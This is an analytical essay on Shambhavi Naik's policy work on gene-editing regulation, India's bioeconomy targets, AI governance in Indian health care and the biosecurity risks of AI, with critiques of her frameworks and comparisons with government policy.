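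She has opposed outright bans since at least 2017. In *A Framework for Governing Gene Editing*, Naik (listed as Shambhavi N), Chandravarkar and colleagues (2017) proposed checks that become stricter as a product approaches the public. Laboratories could experiment freely if they followed scientific standards. Clinical and field trials would need prior approval, and companies could sell a product only after the government had independently verified its safety.

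Her practical objection to bans is that people evade them. *Ethical Frameworks for Deployment of Synthetic Biology in the Indo-Pacific* (van der Kley, Naik and colleagues, 2024) notes that genetically modified food crops have turned up in Indian fields despite a ban, and that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke an informal global ban on heritable human editing in 2018. But weak enforcement undermines lighter rules too. The paper also describes how India has struggled to enforce its biodiversity laws, and its own proposals rely on monitoring.

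The framework drew on consultations with 89 people in 19 countries, including 61 academics. It classifies non-human organisms by how much their visible traits and behaviour differ from those of natural relatives, and by whether they can reproduce in the wild. It uses changes in traits because many changes to DNA have no visible effect, while a single one may matter a great deal.

| | Cannot reproduce in the wild | Can reproduce in the wild |
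|---|---|---|
| **Very different from natural relatives** | Expert groups write rules for each application | Keep contained at first; release only if it proves safe and the benefits outweigh the risks |
| **Similar to natural relatives** | Set safety standards | Monitor after release |

This is sensible for crops because it avoids spending as much effort on a sterile, higher-yielding plant as on an entirely new organism that can spread. But it is a poor guide to biosecurity, because a dangerous microbe may closely resemble its natural relatives and reproduce easily, which would put it in the group that needs only monitoring. A government would also need the risk index in Naik and Ramanathan's treaty proposal, which handles that case better because it considers how dangerous the agent is.

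The report also proposes rules for sharing genetic data across borders, which would require informed consent and anonymity for human data. It recommends consulting the public about particular products instead of synthetic biology as a whole.

### The case for stricter rules

People who want stricter rules worry most about changes that nobody can undo, such as the release of an organism that then breeds in the wild. The Carnegie Endowment's *Modern Biotechnology and India's Governance Imperatives* (2017) listed irreversible changes to the human gene pool among the threats from biotechnology, although it also favoured simpler regulation. Many regulators apply the precautionary principle, acting against a serious possible harm before the science is certain. Critics of modified crops also ask who will lose their livelihood if private companies control the technology.

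The case is strongest for heritable human editing because the people it affects cannot consent. According to van der Kley and colleagues, leading CRISPR scientists called for a moratorium on it in 2023 because it lacked adequate rules. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty ratified by 29 countries, prohibits such editing.

Naik and her co-authors accept part of this argument. They say their gene-editing framework leans towards precaution, and it keeps the riskiest organisms contained. But they object that a poor country may be unable to show it could control an unlikely harm, and so may lose a product it badly needs. This objection is more persuasive for a drought-resistant crop than for a genetic change that a child would inherit. In her 2023 analysis of Indian biotechnology, Naik went further and criticised India's prohibition on some stem-cell and germline research, arguing that knowledge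 cannot improve without research.

When the government drafted guidelines for gene-edited organisms, Naik asked regulators to weigh benefits as well as risks and to offer start-ups an easier route to approval, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Shambhavi Naik presents in a stakeholder consultation at the Department of Biotechnology*. She also pointed out that the draft did not specify who would decide whether an application was ethically acceptable.

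### Modified and edited crops

India now regulates crops largely by whether they contain foreign DNA. In March 2022 the environment ministry exempted gene-edited plants without foreign DNA from the approval process for genetically modified plants. Naik, Suresh and colleagues reported in *Towards India's US$ 2.6 Trillion Bioeconomy by 2047* (2026) that few private companies were developing gene-edited crops, even though India allowed them. Cotton was still the only permitted genetically modified crop. The exemption fits Naik's preference for lighter rules for products close to what breeding could have produced.

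Naik wants India to go further and approve genetically modified food crops. In her 2025 paper she noted that Indian scientists had developed modified brinjal (aubergine) and mustard, and that studies had found such crops safe for people and the environment. She blamed public opposition for the delay and warned that a society can "disregard science", although she accepted that letting society decide may be right in a democracy.

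Her own account gives the public better reasons for doubt than that criticism implies. She wrote that for years the government had not been open about data on the safety and effectiveness of modified crops, and had earlier called the mustard's approval opaque. Publishing the data would be a better first step than telling opponents to be better informed.

### The $300 billion target

Naik's 2023 analysis credited India with a dedicated biotechnology department, a large semi-skilled workforce and manufacturing that may cost up to a third less than in the United States. The main weakness was research. India spent 0.7 per cent of GDP on research and development of all kinds in 2017–18, against a world average of about 1.8 per cent, and many of its skilled scientists left the country. She recommended more investment, vocational courses and international cooperation.

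In *Strategies for Reaching a $300 Billion Indian Bioeconomy by 2030*, Naik, Manocha and colleagues (2024) proposed 15 steps based on this diagnosis. They wanted national research spending to reach 3 per cent of GDP, with most of the growth coming from companies. They also proposed a single biotechnology regulator, matching grants for states, regional manufacturing clusters, a fund to develop venture capital, and agreements with foreign buyers. A specialised group of judges would handle patent cases.

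The Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, was to provide some of those buyers. In *The Quad should Commit to a Bio-hub in India*, Naik, van der Kley and colleagues (2023) proposed a shared biomanufacturing hub that would combine the four countries' strengths and make supply chains more secure. Naik and Todi suggested it could also house a joint research office and align the members' regulations. Two of Naik's co-authors, van der Kley and Pavlich (2024), later connected the idea to health security in *A strategy for Quad biotechnology collaboration*, which recommended joint disease surveillance as an early project.

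The interests of India's partners do not fully match its own. Naik listed as a threat their efforts to bring production home, including an American plan to spend $1 billion on domestic biomanufacturing over five years. In 2026 she and her colleagues were still asking India to negotiate purchase agreements, and they wrote that a biomanufacturing corridor with Australia needed a formal basis.

The government adopted much of the domestic programme. Its BioE3 policy, which the cabinet approved in August 2024, supports biomanufacturing in six areas and provides for research hubs and shared facilities. In their August 2026 update, Naik and colleagues scored 13 of their 2024 recommendations and judged that the government had adopted four, partly adopted seven and not acted on two. The scorecard does not show that their paper caused the changes.

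India also appears to be on course for the target. The Press Information Bureau's *The Rise of India's Bioeconomy* (2025) put the bioeconomy at $165.7 billion in 2024, or 4.25 per cent of GDP, so the 2.6 per cent on Takshashila's programme page is well out of date. The latest figure is $195.3 billion. Naik's *Reimagining India's Biotechnology Governance* (2026) and the India Brand Equity Foundation's *Biotechnology* (2026) dated it to 2025, which has better support than the 2026 date in the Naik and colleagues update. Starting from 2025, the sector needs to grow by about 9 per cent a year, half its recent pace, to reach $300 billion in 2030. If the figure belonged to 2026, growth would have slowed to less than 9 per cent a year and would have to rise to 11 per cent.

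The total is a weaker measure of innovation than it seems. Biofuels, enzymes and other industrial products made up 12 per cent of the sector in Naik's 2023 analysis, while industrial products made up 47 per cent in 2024 according to the Press Information Bureau's *India* (2025). The categories may not match exactly, but fuel policy probably explains part of the rise. In 2025, India reached its goal of blending 20 per cent ethanol into petrol, five years early. In her 2025 paper, Naik called this an artificial market that the government had created for a costlier fuel, and warned of effects on water, soil and food prices.

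That paper argues that society (*samaj*) should create demand and set ethical standards, government (*sarkaar*) should set and enforce safety standards and step in when markets fail, and companies in the market (*bazaar*) should innovate and set prices. Naik concluded that government had taken on too many of these roles, even in vaccines, which it buys in bulk for the public. She wrote that, ideally, society would generate the demand and the state would support only people without access. This is hard to reconcile with her case for universal health care as a defence. As she acknowledged, vaccination also protects people who do not pay for it, so private demand will tend to be too low.

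### Faster growth and tighter biosecurity

Naik responds to the conflict between growth and safety by arguing that good safeguards help industry. In 2023 she cited the Global BioLabs Report, which ranked India in the bottom five of 27 countries for its rules on biosafety, biosecurity and biological risk. She warned that this could put off foreign investors and partners. Surveillance and research money also serve both growth and safety, since a laboratory that develops medicines can help identify an outbreak.

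Her economic plans do not act on this. None of the three recommendations in the 2023 analysis addressed the poor ranking. The 2024 and 2026 plans would expand access to gene synthesis (making DNA to order) but contain no dedicated biosecurity measure. The policy on supply chains and reagents from her Observer Research Foundation chapter would fill part of that gap.

Faster approval can also conflict with safety. In July 2026 the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, proposed a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies could test gene therapies, synthetic biology products and AI-designed medicines under modified approval conditions. Naik thought the sandbox could be transformative. Its safety depends on which checks regulators relax. Her 2017 framework would have kept independent verification before any sale.

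The most direct conflict comes from her proposal to turn the Department of Biotechnology into a full ministry. Naik and colleagues argue that a minister with a budget could coordinate a sector that several agencies now regulate separately. Under their proposal, the ministry would take over relevant powers over food, medicines and modified organisms, and control a growth fund of 500 billion rupees. The department already promotes the industry whose safety it helps to oversee, and the new ministry would have the same conflict of interest with more money and power. Naik's 2024 proposal for a single biotechnology regulator would be safer if that regulator were independent of the ministry.

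## AI in Indian health care and biological research

Naik's work on AI in health care starts from a conflict of roles like the one in her proposed biotechnology ministry. The Indian government makes health policy, regulates care and provides it. In *A framework for the governance of AI in healthcare for India*, Naik and Reddy (2025) asked which of these roles the government should play for each use of AI. Bharath Reddy works on technology and geopolitics at Takshashila. The paper went through peer review at the *Indian Journal of Medical Ethics*.

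### A general method for new technologies

Reddy and Naik (2025) had published a broader method four months earlier. *A Framework for Governing Emerging Technologies* responds to the "pacing problem", the gap between the arrival of a technology and the laws that make it safe. It adapts Eugene Bardach's eight-step guide to policy analysis. An analyst first studies the technology, including its cost, supply chain and maturity, then works out whom it will affect and what moral objections it raises. From those concerns the analyst draws a few objectives for the government, lists policies that might achieve them, predicts the results and chooses a policy. Finally, the analyst explains the choice to people who did not follow the analysis.

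One of their tests is that a well-framed objective should leave room for at least three mutually exclusive solutions. "Protect patients from faulty AI" passes because a government could rely on disclosure, certification or fines. "Certify medical AI" fails because certification is itself one of those solutions.

Reddy and Naik also want governments to separate policymaking from regulation and service delivery. Their example is Indian telecoms, where one department used to do all three. It now makes policy, while other bodies regulate the companies, settle disputes and run the state-owned service. This is a good argument against the enlarged biotechnology ministry that Naik and her colleagues propose.

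The method helps less with the pacing problem itself. Its eight steps take time, and one of them is a long-range forecast of how a policy will work, though the technology may have changed by then. Reddy and Naik point to "soft law", meaning informal arrangements such as consultations and regulatory sandboxes. Officials can revise these quickly, though companies can also ignore them more easily.

### Public and commercial interest

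Naik and Reddy's first framework in the health paper starts by considering three market failures, cases where buying and selling alone leaves society worse off than it could be.

Externalities are effects on people outside a transaction, such as a factory's pollution or the protection vaccination gives to others. Public goods, such as an open health dataset, are things people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. Companies therefore have little reason to supply them. Information asymmetry means one side of a deal knows more than the other. For example, the developer of a diagnostic tool may know about weaknesses that the hospital and the patient are unaware of.

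Naik and Reddy then place each use of AI on a grid according to how much society would benefit and how much money companies could make.

| Public interest | Commercial interest | Their examples | Main task for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Medical imaging, drug discovery, health administration | Require openness about a tool's limits and make someone answerable for errors |
| High | Low | Public health, prevention, diseases that mainly affect poor people | Pay developers or guarantee purchases |
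| Low | High | Processing of medical claims, brain-computer interfaces | Regulate for safety |
| Low | Low | Rare diseases | Ease entry for developers while protecting patients |

Naik and Reddy place medical imaging at different points on the grid of public and commercial interest, depending on where it is used. In a city with plenty of specialists, software that reads scans is mainly a commercial product, so they put it under low public interest and high commercial interest. In a village with no specialist within reach, the public interest is greater, and they expect the government itself to deploy the software.

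Indian practice fits this division fairly well. According to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026), known as SAHI, large private hospital networks and diagnostic chains are adopting AI for radiology on their own. Where specialists are scarce, partnerships between government and companies have played a larger part in introducing AI. One tool, MadhuNetrAI, lets health workers without specialist training screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye damage. Another, which analyses coughs, has screened more than 160,000 people for tuberculosis and raised detection by 12 to 16 per cent.

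The grid has a serious gap because it treats "public interest" as benefit and leaves out harm. Claims processing ranks low, yet software that wrongly rejects a claim can leave a patient without treatment. Naik and Reddy mention an American rule that requires certain insurers to decide coverage case by case instead of by a general algorithm, which suggests that the public has a lot at stake. The ministry sorts AI tools by their potential to cause harm, which is a better guide to how strictly a regulator should check them. The grid is more useful for deciding where to spend public money.

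### Splitting care into tasks

In their second framework, Naik and Reddy break a medical service into tasks. They ask whether AI will replace people in each task, augment what people can do, or add something that people cannot do alone. They answer for three periods: the first 10 years, years 10 to 20, and beyond 20 years.

In imaging, they expect AI to save time in the first decade by helping staff record and process images and make diagnoses, but to have no effect on preparing the patient or the machine. In the second decade, robots might assist with the preparation, and after 20 years AI and robots might take over the manual work under human supervision. Better software might also get an accurate diagnosis from a low-resolution image, which would let India use cheaper scanners.

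This is more informative than asking whether AI will replace radiologists, since the answer differs from task to task. But the paper does not always keep to its categories. It classes writing the report as a new capability, although radiologists have always written reports.

Drug discovery could fall anywhere on the grid, depending on the disease. Naik and Reddy expect AI to find new targets for drugs, predict which compounds are toxic and choose suitable patients for trials. In the second decade, AI and miniature laboratory models of organs might replace animal testing. They cite the founder and head of Peptris, an Indian start-up that sells this kind of technology, who estimated that it could shorten the stage before human trials from five years to 18 months and cut that stage's cost from $700 million to $400,000. He has an interest in promoting the product, and his estimate doesn't cover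 the human trials that would follow.

In patient engagement, AI would book appointments, send reminders and answer health questions. This could ease the workload of doctors, nurses and ASHA workers, the community health workers who serve many Indian villages. Naik and Reddy warn that an unreliable internet connection could give clinics false confidence that patients were following their treatment. They expect AI to support staff in remote areas and replace some staff functions in well-served cities, so they want a gradual rollout that leaves time for retraining.

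### The 20-year horizons

Some of these dates already look too late. Naik and Reddy place AI tools as patients' "first port of call" more than 20 years away, and personal health information based on wearable-device data in the second decade. Less than a year after their paper appeared, the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for medical records and wellness data, according to the Indian government technology newsletter NEST (2025). The launch does not mean that most patients will turn to AI first.

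AI also suggests diagnoses in India's public telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, but the scale is uncertain. The ministry writes that 282 million consultations have used these suggestions since April 2023. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 282 million as the number of consultations and 12 million as the number of patients helped by AI-recommended diagnoses. The 12 million figure is safer to use.

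General forecasts have shortened too. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even if that forecast is a decade too early, a first period of ten years is too long to plan with, because it treats 2026 and 2034 alike. The long horizons are more plausible for tasks that need robots, such as positioning a patient in a scanner. Naik and Reddy ask for periodic reviews, and a fixed interval of a year or two would make their framework much more useful. Retraining also has to start earlier than their tables imply.

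### Health data and genetic privacy

An AI tool trained mostly on data from foreign patients may misdiagnose Indian ones. Naik and Reddy therefore want Indian datasets that reflect the country's range of people and diseases, including its genetic subgroups. They would open publicly funded collections, such as the Department of Biotechnology's 10,000-genome project, to the public as long as donors consent and stay anonymous. They also recognise that uninformed patients may consent only because they think handing over data is compulsory.

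Both conditions are harder to meet for genetic data because DNA also discloses information about a person's relatives and ancestors. Naik made this point to Reuters in 2021, during the debate on the DNA profiling bill, and the Takshashila Institution reprinted her remarks in *Shambhavi Naik mentioned in a Reuters article*. A donor who agrees to share a genome therefore also exposes information about brothers and sisters who never agreed. Naik and Reddy did not address this problem in 2025.

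The bill would have set up a databank of DNA profiles from suspects, offenders, crime scenes and unidentified bodies. In The Wire's *DNA Technology Bill*, Naik and the lawyer Murali Neelakantan objected that India lacked laboratory capacity, that courts trusted DNA evidence too readily and that magistrates could overrule a refusal to consent. Indian laboratories handled about 7,500 crime scenes a year, compared with more than 60,000 in Britain. Because people constantly shed skin cells, DNA at a crime scene may show only that someone had been there. Once a case was over, people would have had to apply to have their data deleted, and they would have had no way to check that it had been.

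Naik gave evidence to the parliamentary committee in November 2019. She asked the government to begin with unidentified remains before moving on to heinous crimes, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Shambhavi Naik presents to the Parliamentary S & T committee*. The committee, which also heard several other expert witnesses, agreed with several of her criticisms in its 2021 report. It recommended destroying data within 30 days of an acquittal and found that courts had routinely accepted scientific evidence without enough rigour, according to ThePrint's *What's in DNA Technology Bill withdrawn by Modi govt*.

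In Firstpost's *DNA Technology Regulation Bill*, Naik wrote that the committee had still not dealt adequately with privacy or capacity, and that parliament should pass a data protection law first. Parliament instead passed the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act in 2022, before the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. The government withdrew the DNA bill, and officials said the 2022 act broadly covered the bill's contents. Jairam Ramesh, the opposition politician who chaired the committee, said the government wanted to avoid the safeguards.

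Indian companies sell genetic tests directly to consumers without robust legal safeguards, according to *Genetic discrimination* (2026), an article in the journal that published Naik and Reddy.

Given this history, Naik is surprisingly confident about regulation in *Conceptual Frameworks for Assessing Brain-Computer Interfaces*, her August 2025 Takshashila Institution paper on devices that link the brain to a computer. She wrote that legal and regulatory mechanisms could largely take care of data privacy, personal autonomy and user control, so she concentrated on human identity and on enhancement, such as healthy people using the devices to improve their memory. Enhancement does raise real questions, but India's handling of DNA data suggests that privacy is further from being solved than she assumed.

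### Liability, automation bias and India's 2026 strategy

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's answer and ignoring evidence against it. Many AI policies rely on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the software produces. Naik and Reddy argue that this is not enough, because specialists may stop using their own diagnostic skills. They want hospitals to redesign the work and train staff to keep judging independently. Yet their recommendations for imaging also rely on a human in the loop to keep diagnoses accountable, even though a doctor can be legally responsible for a diagnosis after barely looking at the scan.

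They hold the certifying doctor accountable for the diagnosis and ask for clarity about the accountability of developers and medical institutions. This does not settle the hardest case, in which a doctor follows an approved tool, as the hospital expects, and the tool is wrong.

The government addressed many of the same questions in SAHI. The health minister launched it in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, along with BODH, a platform for testing health AI, according to IMPRI's *SAHI and BODH*. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare had set up the drafting committee only 40 days earlier. Its members included a Google executive and the president of a health industry body. None came from a patients' organisation, though the committee consulted civil society groups.

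The ministry largely agrees with Naik and Reddy on data. SAHI recommends creating a national framework for data quality and using training data that represent India's population. Its proposed privacy standards become stricter as the risk of identifying someone rises, which suits genetic data better than a general promise of anonymity.

SAHI goes a little further on liability. It would assign responsibility to the developer, deployer, service provider or user, depending on who caused the harm, and judge each case partly by whether those involved had met safety standards. Courts could apply this approach, but it does not settle who pays when everyone has met the standards. To ensure human oversight, the ministry wants hospitals to define what staff and software each do and when a problem must go to someone senior. This is close to the redesign of work that Naik and Reddy had in mind.

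SAHI's main addition is monitoring after a tool is in use. A model's accuracy can decline as patients or equipment change, and a single approval would not detect that. SAHI's main weakness is that it is voluntary, since the ministry calls it a guiding framework and not a mandate. Days before the launch, Chadha (2026) argued in *Innovation, Frugality and Governance* that Indian health AI needed stronger governance because of bias and weak oversight. A voluntary strategy meets only part of that demand. However, India's medical device rules are binding and have covered medical software since a 2020 amendment.

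### Misuse of AI in biology

Naik's main papers on biological weapons are about gene editing, and her papers on AI are about health care and the governance of new technology. None of the papers that the Takshashila Institution listed under her name between May 2023 and August 2025 is devoted to the misuse of AI in biology, though she may have commented on it in a column or podcast. Her warnings about gene editing are not evidence of her views on chatbots or on biological design tools (AI models trained on biological data that predict or design molecules such as proteins or DNA).

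Her nearest published point concerns the scope of ethics rules. The Indian Council of Medical Research's guidelines on AI apply to research that involves human participants or their biological data. Naik and Reddy warned that important work on pathogens, animals or plants might fall outside them. They raised this as a gap in health policy and did not mention weapons. The gap also matters for biosecurity, because a project that trains a design tool on plant viruses may need no human data. SAHI encourages AI research that links human, animal and environmental health and recommends that ethics committees learn how to review AI, but neither step ensures that a committee would review the plant virus project.

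Other Indian analysts have discussed biological weapons directly. The Observer Research Foundation's *A framework for effective risk assessment of AI biotechnology convergence* judged that AI "in its current form" was unlikely to bring about such weapons, but recommended that policymakers prepare for later systems. A 2025 column in IndiaBioscience proposed that India run exercises in which experts probe existing tools for dangerous uses, and that DNA companies check who their customers are. Naik's plans to widen access to made-to-order DNA would be safer with these customer checks.

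Assessments of the risks from current AI go out of date quickly. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers from several universities and companies found no immediate risk in December 2024, but by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its own "high risk" level. Greg Butchello, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, noted before the New Delhi summit that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all warned of biological misuse.

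The best experimental evidence is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that practical skill was still a barrier, as Naik wrote in 2023 about gene editing. But the novices used models from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for trained biologists, design tools or the models of late 2026.

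Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known types of weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic is also evaluating its own models, which strengthens the case for India to run its own tests.
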